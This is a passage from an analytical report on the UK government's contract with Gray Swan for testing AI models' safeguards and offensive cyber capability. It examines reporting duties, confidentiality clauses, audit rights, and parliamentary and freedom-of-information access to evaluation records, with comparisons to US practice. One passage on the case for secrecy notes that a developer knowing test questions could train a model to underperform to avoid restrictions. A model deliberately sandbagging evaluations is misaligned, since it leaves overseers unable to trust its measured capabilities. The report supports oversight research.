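An outsider may not know that a test caused its losses, and DSIT may not know that a result is wrong, unless the evaluator tells them. Several clauses require Gray Swan to report problems to DSIT.

| Clause | What the supplier must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 | That it isn't providing part of the work, or can't | Immediately |
| 6.9 | A material breach | Within three working days of becoming aware of it |
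| 8.4 | A warranty or other statement about the contract that has become untrue or misleading | Immediately |
| 13.4 | Suspected loss, corruption or serious degradation of Government Data | Immediately |
| 33.1 | An actual or suspected breach of the law or of certain clauses | As soon as it is aware |

Suppose an evaluator discovers that its supposedly closed practice network was connected to the internet. The connection is probably a defect under clause 3.3.8 and so a breach of contract. Clause 6.9 applies only to a material breach, which the contract defines as a single serious breach or a number of smaller ones, even if the supplier has fixed them. The contract doesn't define "serious". If an agent used the connection to attack a real company, the breach was clearly serious. But if no agent used it and the results were unaffected, the evaluator could reasonably decide that a single fault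 was minor and tell nobody.

The three-day deadline in clause 6.9 begins only when the supplier becomes aware of the material breach, so an evaluator could spend weeks investigating a fault before it accepted that the breach was material. Clause 33.1 might require an earlier report, because it covers suspected breaches of the law. It also applies to individual staff, and the supplier must not retaliate against those who report in good faith. But if a faulty network harmed nobody, there may be no reason to suspect that the law was broken.

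Whether clause 8.4 applies depends on what the evaluator told DSIT before it won the work. Under clause 2.3, the supplier promises that its tender and other statements during the procurement are true and will stay true, and it repeats this promise with each delivery under clause 8.2. If the evaluator's proposal described the network as closed, it would have to correct this immediately, even if nobody had been harmed. DSIT's cover letter mentions a proposal from Gray Swan, but DSIT hasn't published the proposal with the contract.

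Some faults are discovered only after the work has ended. Clause 6 is on the list of clauses that survive, so the evaluator must still report a material breach it discovers a year later. Clauses 8 and 33 are not on the list. DSIT could argue that they survive anyway, because the list also covers clauses the parties intended "by implication" to survive, but this is less certain.

None of the reporting clauses in the table requires the evaluator to warn the delivery company or the developer, so those companies might depend on DSIT to tell them. Reporting to DSIT can also be expensive for the evaluator, which gives it a reason to call a breach minor. DSIT can ask for a plan that includes a root cause analysis, and the evaluator must carry out the agreed plan at its own expense. If the contract is still running, DSIT can also end it immediately and charge the evaluator for the reasonable cost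 of a replacement, up to the cap.

### The RAND Europe order and other terms

DSIT's purchases through the government's AI purchasing system may have quite different liability caps. The AI Security Institute used this system to order six months of work from RAND Europe, a research organisation, starting in January 2026, on how to monitor AI risks in critical infrastructure. RAND was not testing a model, but its order uses the same kind of form as Faculty's survey of safeguards. Under the order, clause 11.2 of the system's core terms sets the liability cap, which is calculated using the estimated charges for the first year, but DSIT redacted that figure.

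A reader who has only the order therefore can't work out the cap, but the award notice gives the total value as £348,959 (DSIT, 2026). The contract was to last only six months, so the redacted figure is probably about the same.

It is harder to tell which version of clause 11.2 applies. The Crown Commercial Service's *DPS Appointment Form* (2022), which sets the terms on which suppliers join the purchasing system, changes the clause's "£5 million or 150%" to "£1 million or 100%". The RAND order doesn't list this form among its documents, so the original figures may still apply. If the cap is the higher of the two amounts, it is either £1 million or £5 million, and the redaction makes no difference because even 150% of the price is only about £523,000. If the cap is the lower amount, it is 100% or 150% of the redacted charges, probably about £349,000 or £523,000.

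These differences would change the result of the delivery company's case. On the higher-amount reading, the cap for a £500,000 contract would be £1 million or £5 million instead of £625,000. With a £5 million cap, DSIT could recover the whole £3 million from the evaluator, if the evaluator could pay.

The Gray Swan terms may also differ from those in newer short-form contracts. DSIT used version 1.4 of the form, which was for purchases under the regulations before the Procurement Act 2023, and the Cabinet Office (2025) has issued version 1.5 for purchases under the Act. The British documents don't cover how US agencies or the European Commission usually limit a contractor's liability, so the 125% cap is no guide to what an evaluator would owe either of them.

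## What the confidentiality clauses forbid and permit

A company harmed by a test, or a developer wronged by a false alarm, can complain only if somebody is free to tell it what happened. Clause 14 of *Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement*, the contract between the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and Gray Swan, determines who may share information with whom. The clause binds both sides during the contract and indefinitely afterwards, but it leaves DSIT much freer to disclose information than Gray Swan.

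### Whose secret is a result?

Information that one side provides to the other is confidential under the contract if the recipient knows it is confidential, if someone has marked or described it as confidential, or if the recipient ought reasonably to treat it as confidential. The last test is the broadest. If a DSIT official mentioned an unreleased model at a weekly meeting, Gray Swan would have to keep quiet about it even if nobody had asked it to.

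The definition works well for DSIT's instructions or Gray Swan's description of its own tools, but badly for results, because Gray Swan produces them. When Gray Swan sends its report to DSIT, Gray Swan is the provider of the information and DSIT is the recipient. Read literally, clause 14.1 makes DSIT keep the report secret for Gray Swan's benefit and puts no matching duty on Gray Swan, although DSIT paid for the report and owns the rights in it.

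DSIT couldn't easily fix this by marking the report "confidential" and sending it back. Clause 14.2.2 exempts information the recipient already had without a duty of confidence, and Gray Swan had the result before DSIT did.

DSIT has better arguments for stopping Gray Swan from disclosing results. A result usually includes things DSIT supplied, such as which model to test and which attacks it was worried about, and Gray Swan couldn't reveal those. DSIT's copyright would stop Gray Swan from publishing the report itself, though copyright protects only its wording, not the facts in it. Clause 12.1.2 requires Gray Swan to comply with the Official Secrets Acts, which can make it a crime to disclose certain information about matters such as defence and security. English law can also impose a duty of confidence where a contract has a gap.

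Gray Swan would therefore be unwise to announce its findings. But the standard terms contain no explicit rule that the supplier must keep its results secret. Even clause 13, which requires secure systems for Government Data, doesn't expressly forbid the supplier to disclose that data. The withheld specification may contain such a rule.

### The exceptions

Either side may use or disclose information that was already public, that it received from someone else without a duty of confidence, or that it developed independently. The other exceptions depend on who wants to receive the information.

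| Who receives the information | May Gray Swan disclose it? | May DSIT disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone to whom the law requires disclosure | Yes, if it notifies DSIT | Yes, if it notifies Gray Swan |
| Its own auditors, or others "for the purposes of regulatory requirements" | Yes, in confidence | Yes, in confidence |
| Its professional advisers | Yes, in confidence, if they need to know | Yes, in confidence, if they need to know |
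| The Serious Fraud Office | Yes, if it reasonably suspects DSIT of bribery | Yes, if it reasonably suspects Gray Swan of bribery |
| Its own staff and contractors | Yes, in confidence, if they need it for this work | Yes, in confidence |
| Other parts of government | No specific exception | Yes, in confidence |
| Parliament | No specific exception | Yes, on request |
| The public | No specific exception | Yes, if it reasonably considers this necessary or appropriate for its public functions |

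The contract doesn't define "auditors" in this clause. The word clearly covers the accountants who check each side's books. Gray Swan could argue that it also covers a second testing team hired to check its work, but the argument is weak, and a cautious firm would ask DSIT first. A regulator's request for a document probably doesn't count as a "regulatory requirement" unless the regulator has the power to demand it.

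Under clause 14.5, an auditor who receives confidential information must accept terms at least as strict as those in clause 14. The auditor could read DSIT's confidential instructions and conclude that the test was too easy, but might be unable to explain why in public.

DSIT can avoid most of these difficulties. It can hire a second team as its own contractor and show it everything Gray Swan provided, as long as the team accepts the same secrecy. It can also publish, because the exception for public functions doesn't require confidentiality and "appropriate" is an easy standard to meet. AISI exists to reduce surprise from advances in AI, so it could reasonably argue that publishing a finding about a dangerous capability is part of its job. If DSIT has kept Gray Swan's findings to itself, clause 14 is unlikely to be the main reason. A promise to the developer or DSIT's own judgement about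 the danger is more plausible.

Gray Swan has no similar exception for warning people. Suppose DSIT tells it in confidence about a flaw in a model, and Gray Swan learns that a hospital uses it. Gray Swan may not warn the hospital unless DSIT agrees, the information is already public or the law requires a warning. The only exception for reporting wrongdoing to an outside authority concerns bribery.

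Confidential information can also reach a subcontractor more easily than DSIT may intend. Gray Swan needs DSIT's consent to use a subcontractor, but under clause 23.1 it has that consent if DSIT doesn't answer within 10 working days. The subcontractor's staff then count as Gray Swan's staff and may receive the confidential information they need for the work.

### The ban on publicity

Under clause 14.7, Gray Swan may not make a press announcement or "publicise the Contract or any part of it in any way" without DSIT's prior written consent. The firm must also try to prevent its staff from doing so. DSIT is under no equivalent restriction.

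The exceptions listed above don't apply to this ban, because they override only clause 14.1. Read literally, the ban would stop Gray Swan from issuing a press release that repeats what DSIT had already published in its award notice. The contract also doesn't require DSIT to be reasonable about giving consent. It does require reasonableness elsewhere, for example when DSIT decides whether to approve a subcontractor, so the omission may be deliberate.

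It is less clear whether the ban covers findings. An article headed "What we found for the British government" would publicise the contract, but one about a weakness in a model's safeguards that doesn't mention DSIT might not. The clause also limits the value of Gray Swan's right to sell the material it created. The company can sell a test to a developer but can't advertise that the British government commissioned it, so a customer may not realise that AISI uses the same questions.

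### A circular definition

Clause 14.6 is supposed to keep the confidentiality rules from blocking publication that procurement policy requires. It provides that "Transparency Information" is not confidential. For contracts above a certain value, that term covers the contract's content and any information about the work or its performance that DSIT must publish. But the definition excludes "Confidential Information".

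Under clause 14.6, Transparency Information isn't confidential, but the definition of Transparency Information excludes confidential information. If Gray Swan marked its price confidential and policy required DSIT to publish it, these two provisions wouldn't settle whether the price is confidential. If the price is treated as Transparency Information, clause 14.6 makes it non-confidential, so it meets the definition. If it is treated as confidential, it falls outside the definition, so clause 14.6 doesn't apply and the price stays confidential.

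In practice DSIT chooses what to disclose, because it decides which information is exempt under freedom-of-information law and clause 15.3 gives it "absolute discretion" over the extent and form of disclosure. That may explain why it blacked out the charges in the contract but gave a price in the award notice. The circularity makes little difference to whether test results are disclosed, because the procurement rules cover contracts and suppliers' performance, and probably don't require DSIT to publish what a model did.

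The same clause has another error. Under it, information "exempt from disclosure by clause 15" is not confidential either. Read literally, this would remove protection from information too sensitive for DSIT to release. The drafters probably meant information that clause 15 allows DSIT to release, and a court would probably read it that way.

### Whistleblowing

Clause 33.2 forbids Gray Swan from retaliating against staff who report certain breaches in good faith to DSIT or to a "Prescribed Person". That term covers a legal adviser, a Member of Parliament or an appropriate body on the government's official list for whistleblowers.

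The protection covers only breaches of the law, clause 12.1 and clauses 26 to 32. An employee who reported that the firm had softened a finding to please a developer could rely on it, because clause 32 deals with conflicts of interest. An employee who reported that colleagues had tested carelessly or lost the transcripts would be protected only if those failures also broke the law or one of the listed clauses, because the duties to take care, keep records and protect data are in clauses 3, 6 and 13.

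Clause 33.2 forbids retaliation but doesn't expressly permit anyone to tell an MP about DSIT's confidential information, and clause 14 makes no exception for doing so. An employee sacked for telling an MP couldn't enforce the ban on retaliation, because clause 18.1 bars claims by people who aren't parties to the contract. Only DSIT could act on the breach. Whistleblowing law might help independently of the contract, but Gray Swan's staff were probably in the United States, where British employment protection would be hard to use. The ban on retaliation may also lapse when the contract ends, though the duty of confidence continues.

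### RAND Europe's list of sensitive items

The Gray Swan contract leaves both sides to work out later what is confidential. By contrast, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's order with RAND Europe, *Monitoring AI Adoption and Risks in Critical National Infrastructure* (2025), includes a schedule of "Commercially Sensitive Information". The order is for research on AI in critical infrastructure, not model testing, so it shows only how such a schedule works.

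| Item | How long it is protected |
|---|---|
| Technical bid | "The Contract" |
| Cost breakdown | "The Contract" |
| Contact name and details | "The Contract" |

"The Contract" probably means the life of the contract, which was due to run from 5 January to 5 July 2026. In the schedule's introduction, the parties explain that they have tried to identify when each item will stop being sensitive, which supports this reading. If so, the protection was set to end just when a rival bidding for follow-up work would most want to see RAND's costs. The parties may instead have meant the protection to last as long as the contract's secrecy duties, but they didn't write that.

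The protection is also limited while it lasts. If somebody makes a freedom-of-information request, DSIT promises only to "seek to apply" the relevant exemption. The schedule of commercially sensitive information does not include RAND's findings. Other confidentiality rules may still cover them, but an outsider requesting them could point to the omission. A testing contract with a similar schedule could list the evaluator's own attack software but leave out the scores and test settings.

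### How a developer's terms reach the evaluator

The standard form has a basic flow-down built in, even though it doesn't mention developers, so a special clause isn't always needed. Suppose a company lets AISI test an unreleased model and requires AISI to keep the model's name and behaviour secret. If AISI passes these details to Gray Swan, they become DSIT's confidential information under clause 14 because DSIT provided them, and Gray Swan must protect them.

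However, the terms may not match. Clause 14 lets Gray Swan show confidential information to its auditors. If the developer had forbidden this, DSIT would need a stricter term in its own contract, and the order form doesn't contain one. DSIT could have put a secrecy rule in the specification, but under the contract the standard conditions override the annexes if they conflict, so Gray Swan could argue that it still had the right to show the information to its auditors.

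A developer's terms can also restrict DSIT. The contract with Gray Swan allows DSIT to publish for its public functions, but it can't release DSIT from promises to others. An outsider therefore couldn't tell from this contract alone whether DSIT was free to publish a result.

A direct contract between the evaluator and the developer could also limit what the evaluator reports to the government. If Gray Swan learned of a way past a model's safeguards while working for the developer under a promise of secrecy, and then tested the same model for DSIT, it might have to leave the weakness out of its report. In clause 8.1.6, the supplier confirms that it has no other contractual obligations likely to seriously affect its work for DSIT, and clause 32.2 requires it to disclose conflicts of interest. These clauses offer some protection, but both depend on Gray Swan recognising the problem and admitting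 to it.

No government appears to have published a contract that expressly passes a developer's secrecy terms on to an evaluator. Most of the public evidence concerns agreements between developers and governments, and most of that evidence consists of announcements.

### The American agreements

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

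The announcement gives some idea of how sensitive the material is. Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Evaluators from across government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. But the announcement doesn't specify who may see the results, whether the developer can object to publication, or what happens if CAISI hires a contractor.

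Within a week, even the announcement was gone from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported on 11 May that the link led to an error page and later redirected to CAISI's site. Nobody explained the removal, so it may have been political, legal or a mistake. Copies survive elsewhere, which limits the practical loss, but they can't substitute for the agreements themselves.

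President Trump then set up a second system through his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order called for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable ones. Access could last up to 30 days before the developer released a model to other trusted partners. It would be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, among other things. A contractor would probably inherit these requirements, but the order doesn't define them or mention contractors.

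The framework that might have defined them is also secret. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials briefed a handful of companies on it in August and said they would not publish it. The meeting reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and the reviews would cover only models whose developers keep tight control of them, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. By then a coalition from the left and right wanted it released, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), which also noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

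Results have also become harder to obtain. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes reports that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing its findings on leading models' capabilities. That body, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

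An American evaluator could therefore work under an unpublished contract, testing a model that the government obtained through an unpublished agreement, as part of a review with unpublished rules. There is no public evidence that any private evaluator has been in exactly this position.

### The British agreements

More is public about Britain's relationships with AI developers than about the terms of access to their models. The government has published its 2025 memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these describe cooperation in general terms and do not set detailed rules for handling an unreleased model or publishing the results of testing it.

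It is unclear whether AISI has published the full text of any access agreement. Without that text, outsiders can't tell whether a developer may read AISI's findings before publication, ask for changes or stop AISI from naming the model. AISI could answer those questions without revealing anything about a particular test.

### The case for secrecy

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that the evidence can be dangerous. A transcript of a successful attack on a network is also a set of instructions for attacking similar networks. The danger is greater when developers remove a model's safeguards for the test, because the transcripts may then contain answers the public version would refuse to give. Governments may also want to keep knowledge of new cyber capabilities for their own defence and offence. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* made this argument,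 but accepted that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence.

Tests also become less reliable once people have seen them. If questions and worked solutions get into a model's training data, a later score may measure memory instead of ability. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well, or to do badly if a high score would bring restrictions. AISI would then have to pay for a new test and couldn't fairly compare its scores with the old ones.

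Companies have trade secrets as well. A developer may not want competitors to know that a model exists, when it will be released or how its safeguards work. An evaluator's business depends on attack methods and software that a rival could copy.

The best argument for secrecy, though, is that both countries' tests are voluntary for developers. A company that expects the results for its unreleased model to become public may submit only a weaker version, or nothing, and the government will learn less than it would have from a secret test. This argument can justify withholding even a score that would be useless to a criminal.

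The argument that companies would share less without confidentiality is also the hardest to check, because it depends on what a company might do, and a developer can always claim that it would have refused. A trusted outsider can assess danger and test leakage by reading the document itself. The American record gives some reason to doubt the argument about sharing. OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their agreements in May 2026, before the reported order to stop publishing capability reports, so earlier publication evidently hadn't driven them away. This is weak evidence, because the companies may have approved the reports about their own models, and reports on freely downloadable models don't need a developer's help. Secrecy can also discourage participation. Semafor found concern in the industry that firms left out of the White House briefing wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew little about.

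The reasons apply very unevenly to the evaluation record.

| Part of the record | What secrecy protects | What a buyer could usually release |
|---|---|---|
| Test items and solutions | The test's future use, and any working attacks | The number and type of tasks, and items no longer in use |
| Grader and human baselines | Answers contained in the grader | The scoring rules, and the number and expertise of the people tested |
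| Evaluator's software | Trade secrets | The names and versions of the tools |
| Settings the tester chose | Very little | Limits on time, attempts and cost |
| Settings behind the developer's interface | The developer's trade secrets | The model version, once it is public |
| Network settings | Details copied from a real network | Whether the model could reach the internet |
| Transcripts | Working attacks and dangerous answers | Harmless extracts, after a security check |
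| Scores | Release plans, and the developer's willingness to share | Scores after release, with the number of attempts |
| Report | Any of the above that it repeats | The rest of the report |

Some of this information needs protection only for a limited time. A model's name stops being secret when the company releases the model, and an attack becomes less useful once the developer has fixed the weakness. Test questions can stay valuable for years. Clause 14 applies the same open-ended duty to all of this information unless it has become public.

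Releasing everything in the right-hand column still wouldn't allow a full result audit, because a second team would need the tasks and the transcripts. But a transcript that is too dangerous to publish can still be shown to a vetted auditor with a secure computer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to the American process because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres with secure facilities act as independent assessors. This wouldn't fully satisfy a developer worried about trade secrets, since every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

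## Whether audit offices, legislatures and the public can get the evidence

A vetted auditor with a secure computer still needs permission, or a legal power, to see an evaluator's files. In Britain, DSIT can inspect Gray Swan under their contract, the National Audit Office has its own powers, Parliament can ask for papers, and anybody can make a freedom-of-information request. These routes give access to very different parts of the evaluation record. For example, the price of a test is usually public, but even a parliamentary committee may be unable to get a transcript.

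### DSIT's right to audit Gray Swan

Under clause 6.4 of DSIT's contract with Gray Swan, "the Buyer or an auditor" may audit the firm. The contract defines an audit by its purposes, which include checking the charges, the firm's costs, its financial stability, and whether it and its subcontractors obey the law. DSIT may also use an audit to collect information for Parliament, ministers or the courts, or to enable the National Audit Office to examine whether DSIT's spending is good value for money.

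The most useful audit purpose for examining the test itself is to "identify or investigate" an actual or suspected breach of clauses 3 to 33. Clause 3 requires reasonable skill and care, so DSIT could use an audit to find out whether Gray Swan had tested competently. The word "identify" suggests that DSIT can look for a breach without already having evidence of one, and DSIT doesn't have to tell the firm what it is looking for.

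Gray Swan must let DSIT's auditor into its premises to check "records of everything to do with the Contract", and must provide copies, information and reasonable co-operation. Clause 6 sets no notice period or limit on the number of audits, and it still applies after the contract ends. Each side pays its own costs unless the auditor finds a material breach, in which case Gray Swan repays DSIT's reasonable costs.

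These terms would support a thorough process audit. A result audit would be harder, because clause 6 doesn't require Gray Swan to rebuild a test and run it again. "Reasonable co-operation" might include a demonstration of the grader, but probably not a week of unpaid experiments.

The contract's audit rights are weaker for subcontractors. The definition of an audit covers subcontractors' costs and compliance with the law, but only Gray Swan promises to open its premises. The terms that clause 23.4 requires Gray Swan to put into its subcontracts don't include a right of audit. If a subcontractor had run the tests, DSIT's auditor might have to rely on whatever Gray Swan could obtain from it.

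DSIT also decides whether an audit happens, because the contract makes every audit the buyer's right. A university, a developer or an injured company can't use clause 6 unless DSIT appoints its people as auditors. DSIT doesn't appear to have published an audit of any evaluator. Its purchase from SaferAI, described in Find Tender's *Justification* (2025), was for a review of the AI Security Institute's own methods.

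### The National Audit Office

The National Audit Office audits departments' accounts and reports on whether they spent public money well. It doesn't need DSIT's invitation to do this. It is independent of government, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), and its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. The European Court of Auditors has a similar role for EU spending.

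Under the National Audit Act 1983, the Comptroller may see any document he reasonably needs for a value-for-money study if it is in the department's custody or under its control. A confidentiality clause can't override that right, so he can see anything Gray Swan sent to DSIT. His access to transcripts that remained on the firm's computers is less certain, but DSIT can require the firm to hand over all Government Data within 10 working days, so he could argue that they are under DSIT's control. DSIT could also obtain them through its own right of audit.

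The Act forbids him to question the merits of a department's policy objectives, so he couldn't report that Britain shouldn't be testing AI models. He could ask whether DSIT had obtained reliable evidence for its money, which might lead him to the transcripts, and he could hire specialists to read them. It would be well within his remit to conclude that DSIT never checked its evaluators' work, but concluding that a model's true score was 40% and not 20% would need a new experiment, which audit offices rarely run.

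No national audit office appears to have published a report on an AI safety institute or its suppliers. The *Science and innovation* page of the UK's National Audit Office lists an audit of DSIT's 2025-26 accounts, published in July 2026, but no study of the UK institute. The office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) is a general guide to the department, and includes the objective of ensuring that technologies are "safely developed and deployed".

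DSIT explained in a contract notice that the institute is one of its directorates, so the audit of the department's accounts covers the institute's spending. That audit is unlikely to reveal much about any one test. DSIT spends billions of pounds a year, and an auditor checking the accounts as a whole has little reason to look closely at a contract worth £128,770. Thirteen of DSIT's evaluation contracts, from Trail of Bits in 2023 to Prolific in 2025, total only about £16.7 million. DSIT wrote in its annual report for 2025-26 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, but an auditor could confirm that number without learning whether the tests were any good.

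### Parliament

Committees of the House of Commons can call for people, papers and records. The Gray Swan contract allows DSIT to give Parliament confidential information on request, so DSIT could hand over Gray Swan's report without breaching the contract, but it isn't obliged to. If DSIT refused, a committee would need political pressure, and ultimately a vote of the House, to force a minister to produce the papers. The committee has no practical way to compel Gray Swan itself, which is based in Pittsburgh, to produce them.

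Individual MPs mostly rely on written questions. In February 2026 one asked DSIT how adequate it considered current risk modelling for frontier AI systems. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered 13 days later and began by describing the institute's purpose and its work with the national security community. Questions like this can put a minister's claim on the record, but they don't give the MP the evidence behind it.

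The Public Accounts Committee is better placed, because it takes evidence on the National Audit Office's reports and follows up its own recommendations, though this can be slow. The committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) shows DSIT's most senior official, Emran Mian, revising the dates for five recommendations from an inquiry into the government's use of AI. He moved the framework for buying AI to September 2026 and cited limited resources and reorganisation among the causes of delay. That inquiry was about AI that departments use, and no committee appears to have published an evaluator's transcripts or test items.

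### Freedom-of-information requests in Britain

Anyone may request information from DSIT under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 without giving a reason, and DSIT must normally reply within 20 working days. The Act also covers the institute because it is part of DSIT. When somebody asked how the institute was choosing and funding guests for a conference in San Francisco, DSIT released part of the information within a week, according to its *Response* (2024).

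The Act also covers information that somebody else holds on a department's behalf. Transcripts on Gray Swan's computers could therefore fall within it, at least if they are Government Data. Clause 15 of the contract supports this, because it says Gray Swan must tell DSIT within 48 hours if it receives a request and must, within five working days of being asked, provide whatever DSIT needs to answer one.

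DSIT can then choose from several exemptions. Section 43, the exemption for commercial interests, covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm somebody's business. An evaluator's prices and methods are obvious candidates, although the harm from releasing them usually fades with time. To use section 43, DSIT must also show that the public interest favours secrecy.

Section 41, the exemption for confidences, applies only if DSIT obtained the information from someone else who could successfully sue over its release. Gray Swan would struggle to do that, because clause 14.4.5 of its contract allows DSIT to disclose confidential information when answering a request. A developer might have a stronger case if its own agreement with the institute lacks such a term. In that case, the developer's secrecy terms would do more than the evaluator's to keep a report from the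 public.

Section 24 allows a department to withhold information where national security requires it, again subject to a public interest test. Working attacks and detailed test items would probably qualify. If an intelligence agency had supplied part of a test, section 23 would exempt that part without a public interest test. A department could also refuse a request for a large set of transcripts if the work of answering it, including redacting dangerous passages, would impose a grossly excessive burden.

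DSIT makes the first decision, and clause 15.3 gives it "absolute discretion" over the extent of any disclosure. This only prevents Gray Swan from vetoing a release. The person who made the request can still ask DSIT to reconsider, then complain to the Information Commissioner, and then appeal to a tribunal. The Commissioner and the tribunal can read the withheld material, so they are among the few outsiders who might see an evaluator's report, but they would judge whether to release it, not whether the test was sound.

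Recent decisions suggest that requesters usually get the outline of a sensitive document before its contents. In a case about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment, the Commissioner accepted DSIT's use of the commercial exemption (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025). In another case, about the 2024 general election, DSIT at first withheld an entire report on national security grounds, then released a redacted copy during the Commissioner's investigation. The Commissioner let the redactions stand, and that decision is now under appeal (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). Although the requester formally lost, the redacted copy was most of what any challenge was likely to produce.

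A tribunal made a similar distinction in a case against the Home Office, in a decision reproduced by Open Court Data. It found that the national security exemption didn't cover the titles of 26 reports by the department's Extremism Analysis Unit, but that the Home Office could withhold the rest of the requested information. By the same reasoning, DSIT might have to release a list of its evaluations but be allowed to keep the reports secret.

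Even the existence of a test may be sensitive, particularly if the model is unreleased. Departments can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information. The tax authority, HMRC, tried this after Thomas Elsbury, a tax specialist, asked whether its staff used language models. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information and later changed its position. The tribunal ruled in Elsbury's favour. DSIT would have a better argument for silence about an unreleased model, unless it had already announced the test.

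### The blacked-out Gray Swan contract

When DSIT redacted the Gray Swan contract, for example, it cited section 40, which protects personal data, for names and contact details, and section 43 for almost everything else. It didn't cite the exemptions for confidence or national security, although the contract concerned offensive cyber capability. Much of what it withheld is available elsewhere.

| What DSIT blacked out | Exemption cited | What is public anyway |
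|---|---|---|
| Charges | Section 43 | The total, £128,770, in the award notice |
| Start and end dates | Section 43 | Both dates, in the award notice |
| Date of the cover letter | Section 43 | 15 December 2023, in the contract's own order form |
| What Gray Swan would supply, in the cover letter | Section 43 | The subject, in the title on every page |
| Gray Swan's address | Section 43 in one row, section 40 in another | An address, in the award notice |
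| Specification | Section 43 | Nothing beyond the title |

The redactions hide nearly everything about what Gray Swan had to test and deliver, but very little that a spending auditor would want, apart from a breakdown of the price. They also look hurried, because DSIT redacted the start date but published it in its award notice. The exemption only applies if disclosing the date could harm somebody's business, in which case DSIT shouldn't have published it.

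DSIT handled its contract with RAND Europe differently. It published the specification in its *Order Form* (2025) but withheld the amount of each stage payment. The specification gave a maximum budget of £350,000, and the final price was £348,959. It also required RAND to prepare both a public and an unpublished version of its work. RAND was studying infrastructure and had no attack methods to protect, so openness carried less risk for DSIT. Still, the contract shows that DSIT doesn't treat every specification as a commercial secret.

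DSIT made these redactions when it published the contract, and no public decision by the Commissioner or a tribunal appears to have tested them. Somebody could request the Gray Swan specification. Because the work ended more than two years ago, DSIT might struggle to show that releasing the whole document would harm the firm's business. It could cite national security to withhold any attack methods. But revealing whether the specification requires Gray Swan to hand over its transcripts would help neither a rival nor a criminal, and it would settle one of the main uncertainties about the contract.

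### American auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It has a statutory right to agencies' records and can sue to enforce that right, except for activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. Its access to a contractor's own files usually also depends on the contract.

The standard audit-and-records clause, numbered 52.215-2 before the recent overhaul of federal purchasing rules, gives the contracting agency and the GAO different rights. The agency can examine a contractor's costs where the price depends on them, such as when the contractor charges by the hour. The GAO can examine "directly pertinent records involving transactions related to this contract" and interview current employees about those transactions. Both rights normally last until three years after the final payment. The contractor must also include the clause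 in its larger subcontracts, which avoids a gap found in DSIT's terms.

In other ways the clause is narrower than Gray Swan's. "Records" includes data of any type, so a transcript qualifies, but a contractor could argue that a transcript of a model's answers doesn't involve a "transaction". In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), which concerned fixed-price drug contracts, the Supreme Court refused the GAO access to records of costs such as research and marketing because they weren't directly pertinent. An evaluator's transcripts are more closely tied to the contract than those records were, because they record the work the agency bought, so the GAO would have the better argument. But the GAO's right of access doesn't require a contractor to create or keep records it wouldn't otherwise have, whereas Gray Swan must keep full records for seven years.

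American government contracts below a set value usually omit the audit clause. That threshold was $250,000 in early 2024, when Gray Swan's first contract was worth roughly $160,000. An American agency that bought the same work at that price would probably have had no right to audit it unless it negotiated one.

Inspectors general, who investigate a department from within, have broader powers. They can see the department's records and subpoena documents from its contractors, even if the contract has no audit clause. The Commerce Department's inspector general could therefore demand transcripts from a firm that tested models for CAISI, the department's testing centre. Testing led by the National Security Agency would be harder to examine, because the defence secretary can stop certain audits by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security.

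The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which members of Congress requested, covers AI that agencies buy for the government's own use. It found that agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and recommended that they learn from earlier purchases. No GAO report on CAISI or its evaluators appears to be public.

Congress can also issue subpoenas itself, and agencies can't use the exemptions in the American Freedom of Information Act to withhold anything from Congress. In practice, a subpoena needs enough votes in a committee. When members asked in August 2026 why the Commerce Department's testing body had stopped publishing, they were relying on a voluntary answer.

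### American public-records law after *Argus Leader*

The public's position is weaker in the United States, largely because of a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop earned from the programme. The department refused under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outsiders. Courts had generally applied the exemption to information like this only if release would cause substantial competitive harm.

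In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected that test. It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is essential.

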